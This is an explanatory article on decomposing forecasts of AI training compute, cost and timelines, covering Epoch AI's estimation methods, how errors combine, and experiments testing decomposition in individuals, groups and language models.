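# How forecasters break down estimates of AI compute, cost and timelines

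## What does it mean to break an AI forecast into factors?

Decomposition means estimating a quantity that nobody can look up by splitting it into parts, estimating each part and combining the results, usually by multiplying. When the parts are rough guesses, the result is called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi. A painter makes one when working out how many tins to buy from the size of the walls and the area a tin covers.

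Forecasters use the method on AI because many of the companies that build leading models do not publish how much computing power went into them or what it cost, and nobody knows when far more capable systems will arrive. Many public estimates of computing power come from Epoch AI, a research organisation with a database of more than 3,700 AI models.

### Training runs, chips and FLOP

A developer trains a model by feeding it data while computers repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, until it does its task well. The whole process is called a training run. The computers contain AI chips, processors that do huge numbers of calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 sold for $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and a leading project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour,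 and four chips running for five days make 20 chip-days.

A chip-day today contains far more arithmetic than one ten years ago, so forecasters prefer to count the arithmetic in FLOP. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model, while "compute" on its own refers loosely to computing resources. Manufacturers quote a chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, but real runs fall well short of it because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or other chips. A run's utilisation is the share of peak speed it achieves, typically 30 to 50% in large runs, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database.

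For example, OpenAI reported that training one version of Image GPT, its 2020 picture-generating model, took roughly 2,500 days of work on an Nvidia V100 chip. The V100's peak speed is 125 trillion FLOP per second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* assumes 30% utilisation and multiplies these numbers to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how many bits the chips used for each number, because OpenAI had not said and this affects the peak speed.

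Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is about 2,600 times larger, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (21 followed by 24 zeros). People think about numbers this large in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten, and tend to measure errors as ratios. The error ratio is the estimate divided by the true value, or the reverse, whichever is at least 1, so an estimate three times too high and one three times too low both have an error ratio of 3. Epoch AI grades its own entries in a similar way. "Confident" means it is 90% sure its estimate is within a factor of 3 of the true value, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31.

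Developers improve models by using more compute and by finding methods that reach the same performance with less. Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which better methods cut the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, put it at roughly 3 for language models in episode 37 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety research. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic progress accumulated since some starting year. At Sevilla's rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP does as much as a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with methods one year older.

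### Five answers to one question

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 without publishing how much compute it used. OpenAI has newer models, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a test of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 2026, but GPT-5 is a more useful example because there is a detailed public argument about it.

The quickest way to make a forecast is to guess the number directly. Someone who follows the industry might say "10²⁶, maybe". The guess could be excellent, but a sceptic has no steps to check.

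A more methodical estimator might start a formula search, which means looking for an existing equation that contains the wanted quantity without first modelling what produces it. One such equation multiplies the number of parameters by the amount of training data and a constant, and another is the chip calculation for Image GPT. If the developer has disclosed the training cost, the estimator can divide it by the price of renting chips, which is how Epoch AI reached 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Mistral Large. For GPT-5, the estimator can find suitable equations but almost none of the inputs, because OpenAI has disclosed neither the parameter count nor the chip-hours. The estimator has to guess those, so the result is again a Fermi estimate.

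Forecasters can also estimate a model's compute from similar models. A reference class is a set of similar past cases whose outcomes serve as the starting estimate. Most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That would put GPT-5 below about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But the estimate depends on which class is chosen. The biggest training runs of the period include xAI's Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times that ceiling. Epoch AI used a reference class as part of its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. It started from the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued that Opus must be bigger, noted that it might match the scale of "next-generation" models such as Grok-3, and settled on a range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

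Trend extrapolation, fitting a curve to past values and extending it, gives a very different number. Training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or doubled every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). At that rate, compute would grow about 50-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, from 2.1 × 10²⁵ to roughly 10²⁷ FLOP. Extrapolating from OpenAI's own models gives a higher estimate. The company had historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT, and another such increase from GPT-4 would give 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

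So the trend line and the class of state-of-the-art models start from the same GPT-4 estimate and end up at least sixteen-fold apart, partly because they cover different models. The fivefold trend tracks the runs with the most compute, which did not always produce the best systems. Epoch AI gives the example of Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large Meta model that did not clearly outperform competitors' best models. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended an earlier version of the trend, then four- to fivefold a year, as a baseline to be adjusted for bottlenecks or speed-ups.

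The remaining kind of breakdown is the causal model, a set of factors with stated links that show how changing one factor would change the outcome. Epoch AI's argument about GPT-5 is an informal example. Developers train a language model in two stages. Pre-training uses a huge body of text, and post-training then sharpens the model for particular uses. Until recently, pre-training took about 100 times more compute. Around September 2024, researchers found post-training techniques for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because post-training started from such a small base. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could now reach the same performance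 with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

That explains how OpenAI could manage with less, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, GPT-5's immediate predecessor. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI was short of time. Scaling up post-training takes experiments and specially prepared data, and both are slow to produce. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and many people had expected something named GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Under that pressure, Epoch AI argues, OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

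Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, without giving a FLOP figure for GPT-5. The evidence is stronger for some links in the causal argument than for others. Epoch AI inferred OpenAI's motives from outside, and it conceded that OpenAI may also have wanted a model that was cheaper to run. A causal breakdown can help predict what will happen when circumstances change. Epoch AI expected the next flagship to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training had started from a small base and could not keep growing so fast for much more than a year, and because OpenAI was about to receive many more chips.

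All of this concerns final-run compute, which excludes experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI leaves them out of its estimates partly because developers seldom report them. Including experiments may reverse the comparison between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute once they are counted, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

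### Identities and causes

The Image GPT calculation rests on one equation:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilisation

This is an accounting identity, an equation true by definition. Utilisation means whatever share of peak speed the chips achieved, so the equation holds for every training run. Cost has a similar identity. For rented chips, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives it as the price per chip-hour multiplied by the training chip-hours. For chips a developer owns, forecasters usually replace rent with the amortised cost, the part of the purchase price charged to one run according to how much of the hardware's useful life the run used.

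Estimators can use an identity to break down growth in training compute as well as the compute of a single run. Epoch AI did this for the models trained with the most compute, fitting a separate trend to each factor. Peak speed per chip grew 1.41-fold a year, the number of chips 1.69-fold and training time 1.53-fold. Their product is about 3.6, a little under the 4.2 that Epoch AI found by measuring training compute directly. Epoch AI attributed the gap to having data on the three factors for different sets of models. It left out utilisation because it had figures for only 22 models.

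This breakdown is useful because it shows where the growth came from. But the equation would hold whether the number of chips grew because prices fell, investors were generous or a rival had bought more. To make a forecast, a forecaster also has to explain what determines each factor.

Training time shows the difference. Epoch AI argued that developers have economic reasons not to let a run go on longer than about nine months, and that frontier runs would reach that length around 2027 if they kept lengthening at the recent rate. If training time then stopped growing, a forecaster using only the identity would drop the 1.53 for training time and multiply the remaining factors, which gives growth of about 2.4-fold a year. But developers can also anticipate the limit, and could respond by buying more chips. To keep the old pace, they would need to raise the number of chips in a run about 2.6-fold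 a year instead of 1.69-fold. Whether they can depends on things the equation leaves out, such as how many chips the developer has and how many it already uses for research and paying customers. Epoch AI began publishing estimates of this for five leading developers in September 2026, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

The factors also affect one another. Spreading a run over more chips increases the traffic between them, which tends to lower utilisation, so doubling the chips may not double the FLOP. Price and quantity in the cost identity are also linked, since heavy demand for AI chips raised the price of memory, their most expensive component, in 2025. Physical compute and algorithmic progress are linked too. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that developers need to run experiments before committing to a long training run, according to Transformer's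 *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and those experiments use chips that could have been training a model.

Sensitivity analysis, a standard check on any decomposition, varies one input at a time to see how much the output changes. It isn't very informative for a bare identity, because doubling any one factor doubles the answer. In a causal model, the other factors may respond, so the answer can change by more or less than that.

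### Three kinds of target

Some targets are past quantities that were never disclosed. GPT-5's training compute has a true value, and people at OpenAI presumably know it. The criteria for disclosing it are fairly well settled. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers reveal about pre-training, requires the developer to give the compute of the final run to one significant figure, covering all stages of the model. For hardware, the developer must give both type and amount, and naming the chips it generally uses is not enough. Some cases are still unclear, and Epoch AI asks whether a large model's training should count towards a smaller model's total if the large model writes the smaller one's practice data.

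Other targets lie in the future but are due to be published, such as the compute spending of a company that reports its accounts. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have disclosed theirs, and Epoch AI has compared the figures with the cost of their final training runs. A forecast of that spending made beforehand could now be scored. Sometimes the published answer is itself partly an estimate. Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Anyone can count the models on those dates, but only those whose compute someone has managed to estimate. A company may also decide not to publish a figure. If OpenAI had promised to publish GPT-5's compute and then changed its mind, a forecast that looked easy to score would have become a guess about an undisclosed number.

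Forecasters also estimate dates for events that people define differently, above all the arrival of artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe AGI as a family of related concepts with no single threshold. They cite a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work, was 2116, 69 years later. Even with the definition held fixed, changes in how the surveyors framed a question could shift the answer by ten to fifteen years.

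One way around the problem is to forecast something measurable instead of AGI. A popular choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled human. The forecaster still has to say which time horizon would count as AGI, and people disagree about that too.

A forecast is unverifiable when its true answer is undisclosed, too distant or too loosely defined to score. GPT-5's compute is undisclosed, and many AGI dates are both too distant and too loosely defined. Agreeing on definitions would only partly help with AGI. Sarma and colleagues found that even with agreed definitions, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still disagree substantially.

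## When does breaking a question into parts improve accuracy?

Nobody outside OpenAI can check an estimate of GPT-5's training compute, so the case for decomposition has to rest on arithmetic and on experiments with questions whose answers are known, such as how many car accidents happen in the United States each year. Sempere (2022) notes in *Introduction to Fermi estimates* that Fermi estimates are good practice because you can often look up the answer online afterwards. He thinks they are probably most useful when you can't. He claims only that multiplying steps together is sometimes more accurate than guessing directly, and the arithmetic shows when it is.

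### How errors combine

When an estimate is a product, mistakes in several factors multiply, which makes them awkward to add up. Logarithms solve this, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Define the error of a factor as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate minus that of the true value. An error of 0.3 then means an estimate twice too high, −0.3 means one half the true size, and 1 means ten times too high. For a product of n factors:

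total error = error₁ + error₂ + … + errorₙ

Errors have a systematic part and a random part. Bias is the average error, and it is positive if estimates tend to come out too high. The standard deviation measures how widely errors scatter around that average, and the variance is the standard deviation squared. Biases simply add. Variances add too, but with an extra term:

variance of total error = sum of the factors' variances + 2 × sum of the covariances of all pairs

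The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. It is positive if an estimator who is too high on one factor tends to be too high on the other, zero if the errors are unrelated, and negative if they tend to offset each other.

Suppose an estimate is the product of four factors, each with no bias and a standard deviation of 0.15 in log10 units, or a factor of about 1.4. If the errors are independent, the total variance is 4 × 0.15² = 0.09, so the standard deviation is 0.30, or a factor of 2. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the covariances of the six pairs add 2 × 6 × 0.5 × 0.15² = 0.135. The variance rises to 0.225 and the standard deviation to 0.47, or a factor of about 3.

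If the errors follow a bell curve, the version with independent errors has a 90% chance of landing within a factor of 3.1 of the truth, which is almost exactly "Confident" on Epoch AI's grading scale. The version with correlated errors has a 90% chance of landing within a factor of 6, which is only "Likely". An estimator who wrongly assumes the errors are independent will report "Confident" for an estimate that should be graded "Likely".

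A direct guess has its own bias and variance. Judged by average squared error, decomposition wins when:

(sum of the factors' biases)² + variance of total error < (bias of the direct guess)² + variance of the direct guess

Ignoring bias, an estimate built from four equally uncertain factors with independent errors is more accurate than a direct guess only if each factor's standard deviation is less than half that of the guess. The limit falls to about a third if the errors have correlations of 0.5, and to a quarter if they are perfectly correlated. In the example, someone whose direct guess had a standard deviation of 0.4 would therefore gain by decomposing if the errors were independent and lose if they were correlated.

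Adding factors doesn't by itself improve an estimate. Splitting chip-hours into chips and hours helps if the estimator knows something about each that they couldn't have applied to the total, but not if they are only guessing at both.

Correlated errors usually come from a belief that affects several factors. An estimator who thinks OpenAI had more money than it did may overstate both the number of chips and the length of the run. Errors can also offset each other. If an estimator gets the length of the run by dividing a developer's published total chip-hours by a guessed number of chips, guessing too many chips makes the estimated length too short, but the product is still right.

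Shared bias is harder to remove than random error. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) gives the example of two factors that are each 20% too high, which makes their product 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). With four such factors, the product is 107% too high. For factors of equal quality, on a log scale, independent random error grows with the square root of the number of factors, while shared bias grows in proportion to the number. Averaging more people's estimates doesn't remove a shared bias, because it cancels only the errors that differ from person to person.

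Bias can also be the best reason to decompose. MacGregor and Armstrong, who study judgment and forecasting, suspected that people estimating an unfamiliar, very large number substitute a more "reasonable" one that is far too small. Decomposition might let people work with quantities they have some feel for. MacGregor and Armstrong expected it to help when the target was hard to estimate, the parts were easier, and the errors in the parts were not strongly positively correlated.

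### Experiments on individuals

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, ran an early test on 151 students at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. In each class they tried to split the students at random. Half answered questions directly, and the other half answered the same questions in parts. One question was how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in 1970 (the answer is 51 million). Students with the broken-down version estimated:

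- the US population
- the size of the average family
- the percentage of families with a camera
- the percentage of those with a Polaroid
- the number of packs each Polaroid owner used
- the percentage of the film that was colour

The students came in three groups, which gave 13 comparisons between direct and broken-down estimates across five questions. The broken-down estimates were significantly better in nine comparisons and worse in only one. On the film question, breaking the estimate down cut the median error ratio from 21.1 to 2.1 in one group, from 10.2 to 7.0 in another and from 5.1 to 2.7 in the third. There was almost no room to improve on the number of American families, because students who guessed directly were already within a factor of 1.4. Breaking questions down also prevented many very large errors. On a question about pounds of tobacco, 64% of the direct estimates were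 wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the broken-down ones.

Decomposition improved accuracy most where students knew least, as Armstrong and his co-authors had predicted, but even a large improvement could leave an estimate useless. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent in for a radio station's contest, and the answer was 66.5 million. Decomposition cut the median error ratio on that question from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another. The published article misprinted the total as 66.5 billion, and according to MacGregor and Armstrong, later papers repeated that figure without questioning it.

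The size of the gain is uncertain too. Three groups of about 25 direct guessers had median error ratios of 103, 18 and 9 on the tobacco question. The wording and instructions differed between groups, but probably not by enough to explain an elevenfold gap.

In 1988, Donald MacGregor, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic also found that decomposition improved accuracy, in a study of 45 people and 16 problems of the same type. MacGregor and Armstrong later sorted those problems by the size of the answer and by how much people disagreed. On six problems with very large answers and strong disagreement, such as the amount of mail handled by post offices, the pooled direct estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 99 and the pooled decomposed estimates by a factor of 3. On five problems with smaller answers and little disagreement, such as the number of physicians, direct estimates were more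 accurate, with a typical error factor of 1.8 compared with 2.3 for decomposed estimates. The remaining five problems fit neither group.

MacGregor and Armstrong then ran a new experiment with 280 people who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. Each person was randomly assigned to answer directly or in parts, and together they made 1,078 estimates on ten questions. Six questions had answers of seven or more digits, which MacGregor and Armstrong called "extreme", and the other four had answers of four digits or fewer. The table gives the geometric mean of the error ratios, an average that a few huge errors do not dominate.

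| Question | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin (inches) | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US (square miles) | 3,540,940 | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16,900,000 | 7.8 | 11.0 |
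| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23,400,000 | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24,100,000 | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124,000,000 | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4,243,000,000 | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition cut the error on five of the six very large quantities and raised it on three of the other four. Five of the ten differences were statistically significant: the reductions in error for the coin, the area of the US, car accidents and wheat, and the increase for Argentine immigrants.

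Decomposition improved estimates of the very large quantities by a median of about fourfold, measured by dividing one error ratio by the other for each question, which is the natural comparison for errors that multiply. MacGregor and Armstrong overstate the improvement as roughly 20-fold because they subtracted the ratios and took the median difference, 19.8. For the four small quantities, dividing the ratios shows that decomposition made estimates about 1.5 times worse, where they report a 458% increase in error.

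### Car accidents and Argentine immigrants

One of the two most lopsided results was for the number of car accidents, which was 24.1 million. The middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million, so at least three-quarters of the guessers were too low by a factor of 16 or more. MacGregor and Armstrong had predicted this kind of underestimate for very large numbers. The middle half of the decomposed estimates ran from 1.2 million to 63 million. These estimates were more scattered, but they were spread around the true value, so decomposition had removed a large bias.

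The average error ratio of 1.9 in the table is probably too low. If a quarter of the estimates were below 1.2 million and a quarter were above 63 million, the ratio could not be lower than about 2.7, even if all the other estimates were exactly right. One of the published figures must be wrong, but the improvement would still be large.

The direct guesses for the number of Argentine immigrants had much less bias to remove. The middle half of them ran from 2,000 to 20,000, while the middle half of the estimates built from parts ran from 4,000 to 550,000. The true figure was 2,800. People disagreed about each part as much as they disagreed about the total, so combining the parts made the estimates worse. One part was the US population, which MacGregor and Armstrong had assumed everyone would know, but people typically got it wrong by a factor of nearly 2.

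Breaking a question into parts can make estimates agree more without making them more accurate. On the athletic shoes question, it brought people's estimates much closer together but hardly changed the error ratio. Three-quarters of the estimates made this way were above 56 million, while the true figure was 23.4 million.

This undermines part of the procedure that MacGregor and Armstrong recommend. They suggest testing a question on about 20 people, and considering decomposition if the answer is uncertain and the top quarter of guesses average seven digits or more. The analyst should then compare how much people disagree under each method, and guess directly if the direct guesses agree more closely. They did for car accidents, so following the rule would have meant rejecting the breakdown that produced the biggest gain in the experiment.

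Counting digits is a crude test as well, because the count depends on the unit. MacGregor and Armstrong note that the distance from New York to San Francisco becomes a much larger number in inches. GPT-4's training compute has 26 digits in FLOP but two in units of 10²⁴ FLOP. The estimator's feel for the quantity seems to matter more than the number of digits, and someone who works with FLOP counts every day may have a better feel for them than a student has for the number of car accidents.

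MacGregor and Armstrong also chose the cutoff for extreme numbers, changing it from "more than seven digits" to "seven or more" after reanalysing the older studies. Under the original definition, the area of the US, which showed one of the biggest gains, would have been in the non-extreme group. The median loss in that group would then have been close to zero. The experiment included no answers between 4,004 and 3.5 million, so it cannot show where the advantage begins.

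In these studies, decomposition helped mainly by preventing very large errors and did little to improve precision. People who answered directly got within 10% of the true value 10.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for those who worked in parts. Both groups were far too confident. Those who answered directly expected to be that close on 38.9% of their answers, and those who worked in parts expected it on 32.6%.

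In both the 1975 and 1994 experiments, participants filled in a breakdown that the researchers had written, which is a separate skill from writing one. In a small comparison by Armstrong and colleagues, 11 students broke down two problems themselves and 11 used a ready-made version. The students who wrote their own did worse on both problems, but the differences were not significant. Participants also had to guess everything, including facts that a working forecaster would look up.

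In a more recent study, *Fermi problems as tools for understanding number generation and Benford's law*, Burns (2023) gave people the same questions with and without sub-questions and found that the sub-questions did not make their estimates more accurate. Nor did they bring the answers closer to Benford's law, the pattern by which numbers in many data sets start with 1 much more often than with 9. Burns called the study a first attempt to examine Fermi problems empirically, which overlooks the earlier work on decomposition, and he pointed to more rigorous ways of testing the idea. One null result doesn't cancel the earlier findings, but it is a reason not to expect a gain on every set of questions.

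### Groups that decompose together

In the experiments described so far, people worked alone. In the preprint *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) studied people in Argentina who discussed estimation questions in online chatrooms. Participants first answered eight questions alone, then formed groups of four, discussed four of the questions for up to five minutes each and tried to agree on an answer. One question was how many steps there are inside the Buenos Aires Obelisk. A group might compare it to a building of about 20 floors, suppose 10 to 15 steps a floor, and settle on 250. The true number is 206.

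The first study, with 500 people, gave the groups no advice on method. Ten trained raters then scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on how far the group had broken the problem down, and separately on how far it had merely combined its members' initial guesses. More decomposition was weakly associated with lower error (a correlation of −0.20). The groups that decomposed had not started out more accurate. Their conversations were longer, but length did not predict accuracy. Still, the groups had chosen their own methods, so something else about them could explain the link.

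The second study addressed that problem by assigning the method at random. Of 60 groups, half watched a video telling them to split the problem into smaller estimates, and half watched one telling them to share and combine their initial guesses. The groups told to split the problem made smaller errors on average, by 0.26 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which is a small effect by convention. The p-value was 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. The groups told to split the problem also beat 73% of their members' initial guesses, compared with 63% for the other groups.

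In the third study, all 160 participants were told to break questions into parts, half in groups and half alone. The groups reduced their error more (effect size 0.58). They were also much more likely to use phrases such as "too much" or "better", which suggests that members were correcting one another's numbers. Participants working alone improved too, more on the questions they had gone back to (d = 0.28) than on those they hadn't (d = 0.06), though some of that may come from the extra time.

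Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues conclude that decomposition works better for groups than for individuals. The third study does not quite establish this, because every participant used decomposition. Groups may be more accurate than individuals whatever method they use. In the first study, groups given no instructions were already more accurate than the average of their members' guesses. A full test would need to compare groups and individuals, each with and without decomposition.

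These studies extend the older experiments because the groups devised their own breakdowns. The groups' estimates also improved on quantities of ordinary size, where the 1994 experiment had found that decomposition mostly reduced accuracy. But the results are hard to compare directly, because Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues discarded answers far from the median for each question, and the earlier studies found decomposition most useful for those answers. They also compared decomposition with pooling guesses, while the older studies compared it with one person's direct guess.

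### Language models told to decompose

Language models can make thousands of estimates cheaply, so researchers have tested the method on them too. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B on 100 yes/no questions about events in late 2024. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and 37 other prompts each added to it or changed it. The "Fermi estimate" prompt told the model to identify the main components influencing the outcome, estimate each from general knowledge and combine the estimates.

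The researchers scored the answers with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. The Fermi prompt scored 0.008 worse than the control, a difference well within chance. A similar prompt that asked for a breakdown into key events scored 0.007 worse, and one that divided the forecast into time periods scored 0.008 better, but neither difference was statistically significant.

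The Fermi prompt, which had the models work through components, moved their forecasts further from 50% without making them more accurate. The average distance was 17.2 percentage points, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt. Asking the models how often similar events had happened in the past gave slightly better results than the control, by 0.011 to 0.014, but the improvement was significant only in the simpler of two planned analyses.

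This was a hard test for decomposition, because many of the questions had no natural factors to multiply, such as whether an interest-rate average would be higher a week later. The four models, all at least two years old, also did little better than always forecasting 50%, with average scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

In a newer test, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers to 529 real Fermi problems from 15 small open-weight models. They split each model's errors, measured in logarithms, into the part common to all its answers to a question and the part that varied between attempts. For the typical model, the common part made up 91% of the variance. Averaging a model's answers cannot reduce that part, and teams of 30 copies reduced a single copy's error by a median of only 1.7%. If the errors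 had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

All 15 models also overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the switch at around 2 million. MacGregor and Armstrong had expected a similar pattern in people. This accounted for only about a sixth of the common error, so most of it came from something else about the individual questions.

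Fortuna and Bertalanič then tried two kinds of decomposition. In the first, each model in a mixed team of five received a different template for breaking the problem down. The team's error fell by 0.10 orders of magnitude, or 4.6%, but the gain was no longer significant after they corrected for testing six changes. In the second, the models listed their own factors and a calculator multiplied them. This raised the error of a three-model team by 0.54 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 3.5, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%.

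Fortuna and Bertalanič blame the models' choice of factors; arithmetic was not the main problem. They note that multiplying several wrong factors can produce a larger error than one wrong intuition. Giving the models a fixed list of reference values made the results even worse. These were small models with extended reasoning switched off, so the findings may not hold for the leading models of late 2026. Fortuna and Bertalanič also did not test letting a model look up a value for each factor, as people estimating AI compute do whenever they can.

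## How is the computing power behind an AI model estimated?

AI developers rarely disclose a model's training compute, but they often disclose details that help estimate it, such as the model's size or the type of chip. In 2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models trained with an estimated 10²⁵ FLOP or more. Only one figure, for Inflection-2, came directly from the developer's announcement. For most of the others, Epoch AI estimated compute from the number of chips and hours used, the number of operations the model needed, or the model's test scores.

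### Counting chips and hours

For Image GPT, the hardware method gave 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP by multiplying chip-time by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 0.3. OpenAI supplied only the 2,500 chip-days and the name of the chip. The peak speed comes from Nvidia's data sheet, which lists several speeds because chips work faster on shorter numbers, so the estimator has to choose one. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers because it reasoned that a large company in 2020 would have had engineers to set this up. It would not assume the same of a university lab, because most of the few PhD students it asked had not tried to optimise their training runs.

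The 0.3 for utilisation is a judgment, and the method depends on it more than on anything else. Reported values for large language models run from 25% for GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA, and one Google technique reportedly reached 62%. Assuming 40% every time would make an estimate wrong by a factor of about 1.6 if the true figure were 25% or 62%. These figures are from 2022 or earlier, but Epoch AI still uses 30 to 50% for large runs when the developer gives no figure.

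### Counting operations

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the count does not depend on how well the chips performed. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much again. That makes 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

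training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a developer trains a model on the same data twice, the estimator should count the tokens twice. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, so the estimator should count only those parameters.

Epoch AI estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B from its 405 billion parameters and the size of its training data. Working backwards through the formula gives about 15.6 trillion tokens. The method assumes that the number of tokens is known and that the 2-FLOP rule fits the model's design. Totals can also differ by a factor of two because some authors count a multiplication and an addition together as one operation.

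For older or less standard models, the estimator can add up the operations layer by layer. Epoch AI does this for the Transformer, the 2017 design from which today's language models descend. The model had six pairs of encoder and decoder layers, which read the input and write the output. Each pair contained three attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and two fully connected layers. The sum for one token goes like this:

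- An attention layer takes 2.6 million FLOP and a fully connected layer takes 17 million.
- The six pairs take 6 × (3 × 2.6 million + 2 × 17 million), or about 250 million.
- A final layer, which scores each of 30,000 possible next tokens, takes 61 million.

The total is about 310 million FLOP per token, and training takes three times that. The developers used batches of 25,000 tokens for 300,000 steps, or 7.5 billion tokens. Multiplying 7.5 billion by 3 and by 310 million gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

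The shorter formula gives 6 × 213 million parameters × 7.5 billion = 9.6 × 10¹⁸, about 1.4 times higher. The difference seems to come from the attention layers. Each has 16 parallel parts, and Epoch AI's calculation uses an input of 64 numbers for each part, although each token arrives as a list of 1,024. Using 1,024 instead raises the layer-by-layer total to 9.3 × 10¹⁸, close to the shorter formula's answer.

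A factor of 1.4 is a small error for this kind of estimate. Epoch AI also estimated the compute of a few models from both hardware and operations, and the two estimates never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. It recommends using both methods where possible. But that requires developers to disclose a lot, so the comparison doesn't show how well either method works when the inputs are guesses.

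### Working backwards from test scores

When a developer discloses neither the size of a model nor the hardware, Epoch AI estimates the training compute from the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it already knows. It then finds the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score on each curve. The estimate is the median across benchmarks.

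This method assumes that the undisclosed model used compute as efficiently as the models used to draw the curves. Developers' methods improve over time, so a newer model can match an older one's score with less compute, and the curve will then overestimate the compute it used. To reduce this error, Epoch AI drew its curves only from models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. The worst estimate, for DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times too high. Five of the seven estimates Epoch AI lists were too high, as one would expect if some of the models were unusually efficient. Its estimate for Llama 3 405B was 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it left out only that model and 4.6 × 10²⁵ when it left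 out the whole Llama 3 family. Counting operations gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, which is between the two.

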